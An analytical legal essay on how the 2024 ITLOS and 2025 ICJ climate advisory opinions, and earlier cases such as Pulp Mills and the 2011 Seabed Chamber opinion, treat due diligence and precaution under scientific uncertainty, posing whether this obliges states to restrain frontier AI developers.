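# Precaution under scientific uncertainty in the 2024 and 2025 climate advisory opinions, and whether it obliges states to restrain AI developers

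## The two opinions and the legal terms they use

In 2024 and 2025, two international courts gave advisory opinions on states' obligations under international law concerning climate change. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS, or the Tribunal), which interprets the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, gave its opinion on 21 May 2024. The International Court of Justice (ICJ, or the Court), the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, followed on 23 July 2025. An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a body entitled to ask one, and it does not bind states the way a judgment binds the parties to a case. Both courts concluded that states must work hard to keep greenhouse gas emissions, including those of private companies, from doing serious damage. Both also drew on the idea that scientific uncertainty does not justify delay. Parts of that reasoning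 rest on general rules older than any climate treaty, which raises the question of whether it also applies to other risky private activities, such as developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

### Who asked, and what they asked

The request to the Tribunal came from the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law. Tuvalu and Antigua and Barbuda founded the Commission in 2021, according to the online law journal Just Security. The Commission's founding agreement gave it the right to ask the Tribunal any legal question within the scope of the Convention. According to ITLOS's *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2024), the leaders of three states (the two founders and Palau) decided to make the request at an online meeting on 26 August 2022. The Commission had six member states when it submitted the request on 12 December 2022, and three more joined later.

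The Commission asked about the "specific obligations" of the Convention's parties. Question (a) concerned their duty to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution in relation to the harmful effects of climate change, such as ocean warming, sea level rise and acidification, all caused by human emissions. Question (b) concerned their duty to protect and preserve the marine environment against the same effects. Question (a) applies only if greenhouse gases count as marine pollution, whereas (b) covers any type of harm. The Tribunal's press release, *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (ITLOS, 2024), gives the answers in full. The gases do count as pollution, and the judges were unanimous on every reply.

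At the same online meeting, the Commission backed a separate plan by Vanuatu to go to the Court. The United Nations General Assembly requested the Court's opinion on 29 March 2023, in a resolution co-sponsored by 132 member states and adopted without a vote. In question (a), the Assembly asked what obligations states have under international law to protect the climate system and other parts of the environment from human greenhouse gas emissions, for the sake of other states and of present and future generations. In question (b), it asked what legal consequences states face when their acts and omissions have caused significant harm to the climate, with respect to injured or especially vulnerable states, particularly small islands, and to affected peoples and individuals. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) contains the full text of the request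 and the reply.

The Assembly also listed the treaties and rules to which the Court should pay particular regard. The list includes the duty of due diligence and the principle of prevention, but not precaution. Precaution became part of the case because many participating states and organisations raised it.

The Tribunal had to explain what one treaty requires of the states that have joined it. The Court received a broader request. It read the words "under international law" to mean all of international law, including rules that bind states regardless of which treaties they have signed. Anyone applying the reasoning to a field without its own treaty will therefore rely mostly on the Court's opinion.

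The Court's fourteen judges voted unanimously for every item of the operative clause, the formal set of answers at the end of the opinion. Eleven of them also wrote or joined separate opinions or declarations, so the vote does not show that they agreed on each step of the argument. The operative clause contains the duty of prevention and the standard of due diligence, while the Court's remarks on precaution appear in the reasoning before it.

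### Custom and the duty of prevention

A treaty binds the states that join it, while customary international law binds all states. A rule is customary if states generally follow it because they accept it as law, not merely out of habit. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*, and courts often look for it in states' joint statements. In the United Nations text of its opinion, the Court noted that decisions of the conferences of parties to the climate treaties can help identify custom, in so far as they reflect what states do and what they accept as law.

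Both opinions centre on the customary duty of prevention, which requires a state to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to the environment beyond its borders. The duty applies whether the state or a private party carries out the activity.

The Court traced the duty to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada, which ended in 1941. The arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is of serious consequence and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the Court stated a broader rule that did not mention the environment. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the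 Court described respect for the environment of other states, and of areas that belong to no state, as an established part of international law.

The duty arises once there is a risk of significant harm to the environment, even if no damage has occurred. The Court judges that risk by weighing how probable the harm is together with how severe it would be.

### Due diligence, conduct and result

Due diligence is the standard by which a court judges whether a state has met the duty of prevention. It concerns the state's effort and vigilance, so a state can meet it even if harm occurs. The state must have suitable laws and procedures and enforce them with some vigilance. The effort required depends on the danger and on the state's means. For greenhouse gases, both courts called the standard "stringent".

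This rests on a distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result. A doctor has an obligation of conduct, because she owes a patient competent treatment but not a cure. A removal firm that promises to deliver a piano by Friday has an obligation of result, and working hard does not excuse a late delivery. Dimitrakos (2025) explains in *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* that an obligation of conduct requires states to do their best.

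The climate treaties contain both obligations of result and obligations of conduct. Under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, every party must compile and publish an inventory of its emissions, which is an obligation of result. The same article requires parties to co-operate in developing and spreading technologies that cut emissions, which the Court classed as an obligation of conduct. One of the Tribunal's judges asked the Commission to explain which of the duties it had pleaded were of each type, and participants before the Court disagreed about how to class several duties under the 2015 Paris Agreement.

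The duty of prevention is an obligation of conduct. The Court stressed that obligations of conduct and obligations of result are both binding, that neither is inherently more onerous, and that the distinction between them is not strict. A state breaches an obligation of conduct if it fails to use all the means at its disposal, but not if it uses them and the harm still occurs. In practice, the argument therefore shifts from the damage to the state's behaviour, and a complainant has to identify something the state could have done and did not do.

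### Prevention and precaution

Prevention and precaution both involve acting before harm is certain, but they differ in the evidence for the risk. Prevention addresses a known risk, for which there is reliable evidence even if the harm itself is only probable. Precaution addresses an uncertain risk, where the science has not yet settled how likely the harm is or whether the danger is real. For example, a cook who leaves out nuts because a guest is allergic is practising prevention, while a cook who stops using a new additive after a few unexplained illnesses is practising precaution if the laboratory is still testing it.

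The *Trail Smelter* arbitrators required clear and convincing evidence, so their approach was clearly one of prevention rather than precaution. The Court now includes both. States must take appropriate measures where reliable scientific evidence shows a risk of significant harm, and they should not refrain from acting or delay action when the science is uncertain. To connect the two, the Court borrowed wording from a 2011 opinion of the Tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber, which treats precaution as part of due diligence.

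Precaution matters more where the evidence is weaker, so climate change is an odd case from which to learn about it, because so much of the science is settled. The Court described the character of the risk to the climate system as "indisputably established", so ordinary prevention could probably have justified most of the duty to cut emissions.

The best-known statement of precaution is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), a set of 27 principles from the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under it, states should apply the precautionary approach widely, and when a threat is grave enough, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Nearly every phrase of Principle 15 limits how much states are expected to do. The Court writes "precautionary approach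 or principle" and so does not choose between the two names.

The threshold for precaution is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage". Serious damage qualifies even if it can be repaired and, read literally, the phrase also covers permanent damage that is less grave. "Serious" seems to be a higher bar than the "significant" harm that triggers the duty of prevention. A higher bar would make sense, because precaution can apply on weaker evidence.

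The clause on uncertainty rules out only one excuse for delay, that the science is incomplete. States can still give other reasons, such as a better use for the money. The clause also sets no minimum level of evidence. It leaves open whether a strong minority view among scientists would be enough, or a plausible theory with no data behind it. Much of the later law on precaution is an attempt to fill that gap.

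Principle 15 covers only "cost-effective" measures, a term the declaration does not define. On a natural reading, a state must at least take measures that improve safety considerably relative to their cost, but a threat does not by itself justify the most drastic response. The principle therefore does not generally require states to ban whatever might be dangerous.

States are to apply the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities", so a rich state with strong regulators has to do more than a poor state with weak ones. The Court's due diligence standard likewise requires more of a state as its economy and capacity grow.

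Principle 15 is also limited to environmental harm. It opens with the aim of protecting the environment, ends with a reference to environmental degradation, and mentions no other kind of harm.

Courts cannot decide by themselves how uncertain a risk is, or who gets to say so, since these are questions of fact. On climate, they relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a body of 195 member countries founded in 1988. Its experts review thousands of scientific papers every five to seven years and report on the causes, effects and possible remedies of climate change. Government representatives agree on the wording of each report's summary for policymakers line by line in a plenary session, but they accept or adopt the longer text behind it without that scrutiny.

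The IPCC also grades the uncertainty of the findings in its reports. "Likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" means at least 90 per cent. ITLOS noted that no participant in its proceedings challenged the authority of these reports, and the participants before the Court agreed that they are the best available science.

### The question about AI

Both requests were limited to greenhouse gases and their effects. But the answers are based on older rules that concern any activity within a state's jurisdiction or control, and a company that trains AI models is within some state's jurisdiction, just as a power station is. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are mostly private, and experts disagree about how likely those models are to cause grave harm.

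The Court described its task as stating the existing law without legislating. The question about AI is likewise whether existing law, through the duty of prevention and the precautionary approach as the two courts understand it, already obliges a state to restrain frontier developers within its jurisdiction, whether by compulsory reporting, licensing, a halt or a ban. Whether regulation would be wise is a separate question.

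## Precaution in the case law before 2024

Four proceedings between 1997 and 2011 produced the main decisions on uncertain environmental harm before 2024. In the earliest, a state argued that uncertain dangers justified its breach of a treaty, and lost. In the latest, the Tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber advised that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards a plausible but unproven risk. The two results are compatible because the first case was about whether uncertain danger could excuse a breach, while the second was about a state's duty to take such danger into account.

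### Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros (1997)

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube to produce electricity, improve navigation and protect against floods. The largest power plant was to be at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia, with a second dam downstream at Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989, abandoned it that October, and gave notice in May 1992 that it was ending the treaty. The dispute reached the Court, where Slovakia took Czechoslovakia's place.

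Hungary objected on ecological grounds. The plan was to release water through the Gabčíkovo plant in two daily surges, when demand for power peaked. Hungary predicted that groundwater would fall, that the river's animals and plants would die out, and that the wells supplying two-thirds of Budapest's water would yield much less. Slovakia called these predictions exaggerated, citing its own studies. It accepted that problems could have arisen but argued that engineers could have remedied most of them.

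Hungary relied on necessity, a defence in customary law that can excuse a state for breaking an obligation. The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and the state must not have helped to bring the situation about. In its 1997 judgment, the International Court of Justice readily accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest. The plea failed mainly because Hungary had not established such a peril. The uncertainties it raised, however serious, were not enough by themselves, and "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril' could not suffice".

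The Court accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if the evidence available when the state acts already shows it to be certain and inevitable. Hungary had no such evidence. A committee of its own Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were completed, so the evidence that might have proved the peril would have come only once the project was running.

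Hungary also had other options. It could have dumped gravel in the river to counter erosion, or purified river water for Budapest, and the Court did not consider the higher cost of purification decisive. Hungary had even asked to speed up the works a few months before it stopped them. Because the plea failed on several conditions, the Court did not need to decide whose science was better, and declined to.

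Hungary invoked precaution by name in a separate argument. It claimed that the duty not to damage another state's territory had grown into a duty, owed to all states, to prevent damage under the "precautionary principle", and that this duty ruled out performing the treaty. The Court did not decide whether the principle was law. It held that new environmental norms were relevant to how the parties carried out the treaty, whose articles on water quality and nature allowed the parties to take them into account. It also observed that both sides agreed on the need for precautionary measures but disagreed about what those meant for the project.

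The judgment makes it hard for a state to use scientific uncertainty as a defence for breaking a treaty. A government that licenses or halts a private project at home usually breaks no treaty and so does not need the defence.

### Southern Bluefin Tuna (1999)

Australia, Japan and New Zealand divided the catch of southern bluefin tuna through a joint commission. In 1998 Japan began an experimental fishing programme on top of its agreed share and planned further rounds for each year from 1999 to 2001. Australia and New Zealand started arbitration in July 1999. They asked the Tribunal for provisional measures, which are binding interim orders, to apply until the arbitrators could take up the case.

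All three states accepted that the stock was at its lowest level in history, but they disagreed about whether Japan's extra catch would make things worse. Australia and New Zealand argued that it could endanger the stock's existence. Japan replied that the evidence showed no further threat, and that the disputed experimental fishing was the only way to find out reliably how well the stock might recover. Japan also argued that the dispute was scientific rather than legal.

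In its order of August 1999 in the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases*, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea acknowledged that it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but found that the parties should act "with prudence and caution" and that measures were urgent. By 18 votes to 4, it held each state to its last agreed catch, which was 5,265 tonnes for Australia, 6,065 for Japan and 420 for New Zealand. By 20 votes to 2, it barred experimental fishing unless the other parties agreed or the catch counted towards the state's own share. The order allowed commercial fishing to continue within these limits.

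Australia and New Zealand had also asked the Tribunal to order the parties to follow the precautionary principle while the dispute lasted. The Tribunal did not do so, and the word "precautionary" appears in its order only where it sets out the parties' claims. Lawyers have since treated the order as precautionary even though the Tribunal did not call it that, which seems a fair description of what the judges did.

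The tuna order is a weaker precedent than it looks, though. Interim orders are meant to keep a situation stable until a final ruling, and the Convention on the Law of the Sea allows them to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, so the judges could act on less evidence than a final ruling would need. The parties also agreed on the basic danger, and only the effect of particular catches and remedies was uncertain. In 2000 the arbitrators decided that they had no jurisdiction and revoked the order, so no tribunal ever ruled on the merits.

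### The International Law Commission's articles (2001)

Neither case gave a general account of what counts as a risk. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law, gave one in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The articles cover activities that international law does not prohibit but that risk causing significant harm across a border "through their physical consequences".

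The definition of risk covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. It includes a factory that will very probably pollute a neighbouring country's river, and a dam that is very unlikely to burst but stands above a foreign city. The Commission's commentary judges risk objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a government cannot avoid its obligations by failing to look for risks.

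A probability can be low without being uncertain. Engineers may know quite precisely how rarely a certain type of dam fails, and if everyone accepts that the chance is one in ten thousand, the risk is a matter for prevention rather than precaution. The definition clearly covers a small, known chance of disaster but helps less when the chance is disputed, although it makes clear that a state cannot dismiss a disaster merely because it is unlikely.

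The articles impose a duty of due diligence and rely on authorisation to prevent harm. A state must require prior permission for any such activity on its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control, whether a private company or a public body carries it out. It must base its decision on an assessment of possible cross-border harm. The requirement also covers activities already under way. If an operator breaks the terms of its permission, the state must act, where necessary by withdrawing it. In a commentary on an earlier draft, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (1998), the Commission had already placed prevention "in the context of authorization and regulation of hazardous activities".

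Pemmaraju (2023), the Commission's former special rapporteur, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the United Nations General Assembly took note of the articles. States have never turned them into a convention, so they are binding only so far as they match customary international law. Courts nevertheless cite them as a careful statement of what prevention involves, as the Seabed Chamber did in 2011.

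### Pulp Mills (2010)

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay, and the two countries' 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, governs its use. Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on its bank near the town of Fray Bentos. The Spanish backers of one mill gave up the project in September 2006, according to Maljean-Dubois and Richard in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*. A Finnish company, Botnia, built the other through Uruguayan companies it formed for the purpose. Payne's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010) describes this mill as one of the largest in the world. It began production in November 2007, eighteen months after Argentina took the dispute to the Court.

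In *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina argued before the International Court of Justice that the Statute of the River Uruguay took a precautionary approach and that this reversed the burden of proof, so Uruguay would have to show the pulp mill was safe. Uruguay contested this. The Court accepted that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" to interpreting and applying the Statute, but held that it does not reverse the burden of proof. Argentina had to prove the harm it alleged, and the Court found no conclusive evidence that the mill's discharges had damaged the river.

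Uruguay did lose on procedure, because it authorised the mills before informing the joint river commission, which the treaty required it to do first. The Court's press release, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), reports that Uruguay breached its duties to co-operate but not its duties to protect the environment. The Court treated its declaration of the procedural breach as sufficient redress, and the operating mill stayed open.

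The burden of proof matters most where evidence is limited, so the ruling removed much of the help that precaution might have given a complaining state. In *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, the judge objected that both parties had invoked the principles of prevention and precaution, but the Court had "preferred not to dwell upon them".

The ruling applies only to proof in a lawsuit between two states. A state can still write the opposite rule into its own licensing law and require a company to demonstrate safety before it begins.

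Two other parts of the judgment have probably had more influence than the remark on precaution. The Court explained that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, exercise "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement" and maintain administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring their activities.

The Court also found that states had accepted environmental impact assessment so widely that general international law may now require it wherever a proposed industrial activity may do significant harm across a border. A state that skips the assessment has not been diligent. Requiring an assessment partly serves the purpose of precaution, because a state has to investigate before anyone has proved that the danger is real. But the Court added that general international law does not specify what an assessment must contain, which leaves a state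 considerable freedom to decide how thorough it should be.

### The Seabed Chamber's opinion (2011)

The most important earlier decision was the Seabed Chamber's first, on the duties and liability of states that sponsor deep-sea mining. Under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals of the deep seabed beyond national waters are the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority manages them. In 2008 Nauru, a small Pacific island state, sponsored an application by a private company, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc., to explore for metal-rich nodules. Nauru lacked the money and technology to mine by itself, and in 2010 it told the Authority that its liability for a mining accident might exceed everything it owned. The Authority's Council then asked the Chamber three general questions about sponsoring states' duties and liability, and all eleven judges agreed on the answers.

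A private company may mine the deep seabed only if a state sponsors it. It needs sponsorship from its state of nationality and, if another state or its nationals effectively control it, from that state too, though either state may refuse. Sponsorship is required because the Convention binds states and not companies, so the sponsor has to apply the rules to the company through its own law.

The Convention gives the sponsoring state a "responsibility to ensure" that its contractor complies. In *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), the Chamber read this as an obligation of conduct, a duty "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". The Chamber considered that a state cannot reasonably be blamed for every violation by a private company, but that it should not escape responsibility by invoking the rule that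 private conduct is not attributable to the state.

The sponsoring state must have laws, regulations and administrative measures in force and keep them under review. A private contract with the company is not enough, partly because outsiders may never see it and so could not check whether the state had met its obligations. The state may choose its measures, but it must do so reasonably and in good faith. It is liable for damage only if its own failure caused the damage, and a court may not presume causation.

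How much diligence a state owes depends on current scientific knowledge and on the risk of the activity. In paragraph 117 the Chamber called due diligence "a variable concept" and said that measures good enough at one time may fall short later as science and technology advance. The standard also "has to be more severe for the riskier activities". Prospecting for minerals is generally less risky than exploration, and exploration less risky than exploitation, so a state may need to supervise the same company more closely as its project advances, even though the state's legal duty has not changed.

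In paragraph 131, the Chamber stated that the precautionary approach is "an integral part" of a sponsoring state's general obligation of due diligence. This obligation requires the state to take all appropriate measures to prevent damage even where scientific evidence about the scope and possible harm of an activity is insufficient, provided "there are plausible indications of potential risks". A state that disregarded those risks would not meet this obligation.

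This test partly supplies the minimum level of evidence that Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration lacks. A bare possibility of harm is not enough, because there must be a plausible indication of the risk. But the Chamber gave no examples and did not say who judges plausibility. It also left unclear how much a state must then do. It described the breach as disregarding the risk, and a state that investigates a risk and responds modestly has not disregarded it. Yet it described the duty as taking all appropriate measures, which may require much more, and a cautious government would plan to meet that higher standard.

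The Chamber also accepted that precaution may require more of developed states, because Principle 15 takes account of states' capabilities. The relevant measure is a state's scientific knowledge and technical capability in the field concerned. Sponsoring states otherwise have the same general duties. The Chamber reasoned that if developing states could regulate more lightly, companies from developed states would set up subsidiaries there, and those states would become sponsors "of convenience".

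### How far the opinion depended on mining rules

The Authority's regulations on exploring for nodules and for sulphides, another kind of mineral deposit, already required sponsoring states to follow the precautionary approach of Principle 15. The Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that these regulations turned a non-binding statement into a binding obligation. On a narrow reading, the Chamber needed only that obligation to reach its result, and the broader sentences of paragraph 131 added little.

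The Chamber's only application of the broader duty supports this. The standard contract for sulphides required the company to take a precautionary approach, but the contract for nodules did not mention one. The Chamber held that the general duty of due diligence still required states sponsoring nodule projects to impose that approach on their companies. But the nodules regulations already required those states to apply a precautionary approach, so the Chamber never considered a sponsor whose precautionary duty came only from due diligence.

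The Chamber clearly meant the duty to extend further than the narrow reading allows. It wrote that the duty applies "even outside the scope of the Regulations", and repeated the point in its formal reply, so this was not a passing remark. It took its account of due diligence from *Pulp Mills* and the International Law Commission's articles, neither of which concerns seabed mining. It also compared the sponsor's duty "to ensure" with the Convention's general rule on pollution from activities under a state's jurisdiction or control, which applies without sponsorship.

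In its 2011 advisory opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber cited little authority for linking precaution to due diligence. It found the link "implicit" in the 1999 Southern Bluefin Tuna order, an interim order that was also made under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and did not adopt the term "precautionary".

The Chamber was more careful about whether precaution is customary law. It observed in paragraph 135 that a growing number of treaties and other instruments had incorporated the precautionary approach, and that this had "initiated a trend" towards making it customary law, but it did not find that the approach already was. Part of its evidence was the Authority's own regulations, which bind a specialised group of states in a specialised industry. The Chamber also cited the Court's remark in *Pulp Mills* that precaution may be relevant to interpreting a treaty, but left out the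 rest of the sentence, in which the Court refused to reverse the burden of proof.

Paragraph 131 provides a basis for precaution that does not depend on the trend. Custom already contained a duty of prevention, with due diligence as its standard. If due diligence includes taking plausible risks seriously, then precaution binds every state through that duty, whether or not it has become a customary rule of its own. This reasoning is attractive and not obviously limited to mining. But a sponsoring state has chosen to vouch for a particular company in an area that belongs to everyone, so one could reasonably expect more of it than of a state that merely has the company on its territory. In 2011 no international court had yet extended the reasoning to states in general.

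## The law of the sea tribunal's opinion of May 2024

In May 2024 the full Tribunal extended the Seabed Chamber's account of due diligence and precaution from mining to greenhouse gas emissions, and applied it to every state that has joined the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Convention dates from 1982 and does not mention climate change, so the Tribunal first had to decide whether the treaty's rules on pollution covered emissions.

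### Greenhouse gases as marine pollution

The Convention defines pollution of the marine environment by a general test rather than a list of pollutants. ITLOS divided the test into three conditions, all of which must hold: there must be a substance or a form of energy; humans must introduce it into the sea, directly or indirectly; and this must cause, or be likely to cause, harmful effects, such as damage to marine life or hazards to human health.

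Carbon dioxide is a substance, and the ocean takes up about a quarter of what human activities release. Emissions also add energy to the sea indirectly, because the gases trap heat and the ocean has absorbed more than 90 per cent of the excess. The dissolved gas makes seawater more acidic, while the heat warms the water and helps raise sea levels. The Tribunal found that these changes harm the marine environment in the ways the definition describes, and concluded that the emissions are pollution.

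Few states had resisted this conclusion. Longo (2025), in *Beyond Climate Change Obligations*, lists China, Brazil and Indonesia as the exceptions. Some participants objected that the Tribunal would be legislating by counting the gases as pollution. The Tribunal did not answer them directly, but its reasoning stays close to the ordinary meaning of the words in the definition.

The phrase "likely to result" extends the definition to potential harm. The Tribunal noted that the definition does not specify how likely or how serious the harm must be.

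### All necessary measures

Once emissions count as pollution, Article 194 of the Convention applies to them. Its first paragraph requires states to take all measures "necessary to prevent, reduce and control" marine pollution from any source, using the best practicable means at their disposal and in accordance with their capabilities. ITLOS read "necessary" broadly, to include measures that help achieve this aim as well as indispensable ones. For climate change, the central measure is cutting emissions.

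Each state chooses its own measures, but it cannot decide for itself whether they are sufficient, because the test of necessity is objective. The Tribunal said that a state should consider the science, international rules and standards on climate change, and its own means and capabilities. States with greater means must do more, but a state with few resources must still do what it can and may not use its limited means as an excuse for undue delay. Measures must also respect the rights that the Convention gives other states, such as navigation.

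The most important international standards are those of the 2015 Paris Agreement. The Tribunal rejected some participants' argument that a state complying with the Agreement has done everything Article 194 of the Convention requires. It accepted that the Agreement's temperature goal and timeline help determine which measures are necessary. But Article 194 imposes a legal obligation separate from the Agreement, which lets each party set its own contribution. A state therefore cannot meet that obligation merely by taking part in global climate efforts, and must also act individually where appropriate.

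Article 194 does not require states to stop emissions immediately. The Tribunal's stated reason was that gases already in the atmosphere would continue to cause harm even if emissions stopped. This reason is weak by itself, since a factory that has poisoned a lake would normally have to stop discharging even if the lake stayed poisoned for years.

The wording of the article gives better support, because a state can "prevent" only future pollution, while "reduce and control" implies that some already exists. The Tribunal took the combination to mean that nobody can prevent all pollution at all times. States must therefore reduce existing pollution from emissions and eventually prevent it altogether. The Tribunal considered this consistent with the Paris Agreement, under which global emissions should peak as soon as possible, fall rapidly, and come into balance with removals in the second half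 of the century.

The tribunal's remark about cessation concerns pollution already under way across whole economies. It probably does not rule out a duty under Article 194 to halt a particular activity. The duty to prevent covers sources of pollution that do not yet exist.

### The weight of the scientific consensus

ITLOS relied on the IPCC's work as the best available science and described it as reflecting "the scientific consensus". It drew on the IPCC's findings that the risks become much worse if warming exceeds 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, and that staying within this limit requires net zero carbon dioxide emissions worldwide around 2050. It also quoted the IPCC's finding that "deep, rapid, and sustained" cuts in greenhouse gases are necessary. IGSD's casebook supplement, *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026), notes that all three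 international advisory opinions on climate change, including the one from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, make this observation.

The participants disagreed about what the IPCC's findings required of states. Some argued that states must, at a minimum, take every measure objectively necessary to keep warming from exceeding 1.5°C, even temporarily. Others replied that science is only one relevant factor, and that making the 1.5°C limit binding would "elevate scientific information to the status of a legal obligation" and ignore considerations that might support a different conclusion.

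The Tribunal held that science plays a "crucial role" in determining which measures are necessary but does not settle the question alone. This seems right, because the IPCC can report how much worse 2°C would be than 1.5°C, but it cannot decide how much of that risk the world should accept or who should pay to avoid it. Governments negotiated the 1.5°C goal itself. The Tribunal still gave the goal considerable weight, naming it in its conclusion on Article 194 among the things that states should take into account.

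*“Stringent Due Diligence”, Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States*, a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, criticises the Tribunal for not saying which other factors states should weigh against the science. That is not quite fair, because the Tribunal had named international rules and national capabilities a few paragraphs earlier. But it did not explain how to weigh them, and a government that wanted to do less than the IPCC's findings suggest could exploit that gap.

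### Precaution as a duty

ITLOS invoked precaution twice in its reasoning on Article 194. In paragraph 213, on necessary measures, it stated that "scientific certainty is not required" and that states lacking it "must apply the precautionary approach" when they regulate marine pollution from greenhouse gases. This is much firmer than the Court's remark in *Pulp Mills* that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" to interpreting a treaty.

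The Convention does not mention precaution, but the Tribunal held that precaution is "implicit in the very notion of pollution of the marine environment", because the definition of pollution includes potential harm. This reasoning is open to question, since ordinary prevention already addresses harm that is likely but has not happened yet. A definition that covers likely harm does not obviously cover harm whose likelihood nobody can estimate. The definition arguably leaves open how likely the harm must be, but that would extend it to harm of low probability, which is different from harm of uncertain probability.

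Paragraph 242 gives a second basis for precaution, the obligation of due diligence. The Tribunal quoted the Seabed Chamber's statement that precaution is "an integral part" of due diligence. It concluded that states would not meet that obligation if they "disregarded or did not adequately account for" the risks of activities under their jurisdiction or control, even if there is insufficient evidence of how probable or severe the harm would be.

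The tribunal's wording is stricter than the Chamber's, which mentioned only disregarding a risk. A state that investigates a danger and then does very little may now be in breach, because its response must be adequate.

The Tribunal also left out the Chamber's condition that there must be "plausible indications" of a risk. It probably did not mean to abandon the condition, since the evidence on climate change was far stronger than the condition requires and the Tribunal relied on the paragraph of the 2011 opinion that contains it. Read alone, though, the 2024 passage sets no minimum level of evidence. Neither passage repeats the Rio Declaration's limit to cost-effective measures, although cost can still matter through a state's economic and financial capabilities.

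The Tribunal only repeated the Chamber's 2011 remark about a trend towards customary status for precaution, and did not say how far that trend had advanced since. It did not need to, because it was interpreting a treaty. Cheigh (2024), in *Understanding Stringent Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, still regards the customary status of precaution as controversial, because international courts have not sufficiently recognised it. A state outside the Convention could therefore accept the whole opinion and still deny that precaution binds it as a separate rule of custom.

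Precaution has its clearest practical effect in the opinion's discussion of environmental impact assessment. Under Article 206, a state must assess a planned activity if it has "reasonable grounds for believing" that the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the marine environment. The arbitrators in the 2016 *South China Sea* case had found that this wording leaves the state some discretion. ITLOS held that whether an activity may cause such harm is an objective matter of facts and scientific knowledge, and that the precautionary approach may restrict the state's discretion. A government would therefore find it hard to justify skipping an assessment merely because the harm is unproven. The assessment can also cover cumulative effects, which matters because a single project's emissions may be insignificant in isolation.

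### Why the standard is stringent

Article 194 imposes a duty of due diligence, which ITLOS described much as earlier decisions had. How much diligence a state owes already depended on scientific knowledge and the risk of harm, and ITLOS added international rules and standards, as well as the urgency of the situation.

The Tribunal found that greenhouse gas emissions pose a high risk because the harm is foreseeable and severe. The IPCC had found, with very high confidence, that the risks and losses grow with every increment of warming. The Tribunal also noted that scientists broadly agree that warming above 1.5°C would have severe consequences for the marine environment. It therefore concluded that the standard of due diligence "needs to be stringent". Mauritius, Belize and the Commission that requested the opinion had all argued for such a standard, as Cheigh reports. Some participants went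 further and argued that Article 194 contains an obligation of result, but the Tribunal did not accept this.

ITLOS reached the same standard under Article 192, the general duty to protect and preserve the marine environment, but put more emphasis there on irreversible damage. The IPCC had found that sea level rise, ocean warming and acidification are irreversible for centuries or longer. ITLOS also quoted the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* judgment, in which the Court rejected Hungary's plea but called for vigilance and prevention because environmental damage is often irreversible and reparation has its limits.

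The second paragraph of Article 194 requires states to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not cause pollution damage to other states, and that pollution does not spread beyond the areas where they exercise sovereign rights. The Tribunal held that the standard for this duty "can be even more stringent". It acknowledged that it would be difficult to show how one state's emissions had damaged another state, but treated this as a problem of proving causation that does not affect whether the duty applies.

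Some participants argued that, for emissions, the second paragraph requires nothing beyond the first. The Tribunal disagreed, because that reading would leave the second paragraph without effect. But it named no measure that only the second paragraph requires. Because greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere, every tonne has effects across borders, so the higher level of diligence would seem to apply to all emissions. The distinction makes more sense for local pollution, some of which stays within one state's waters.

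### The debate over "stringent"

The Tribunal did not define "stringent". Fitzmaurice and Ivanova call the standard a key innovation of the opinion. The Centre for International Sustainable Development Law (CISDL) says the standard provides a framework for assessing what states do over time, and so prepares the way for holding them responsible.

A post on EJIL: Talk! is more critical. The Tribunal warned that a state incurs international responsibility if it fails to take all necessary measures, but it left states to guess what a stringent standard demands. The post finds little guidance beyond dictionary definitions and the link to precaution, and warns that such a vague standard could cover too much or too little. It also asks who has the final word on what precaution requires. The candidates include the IPCC, the institutions of the climate treaties, and the Tribunal in a later case.

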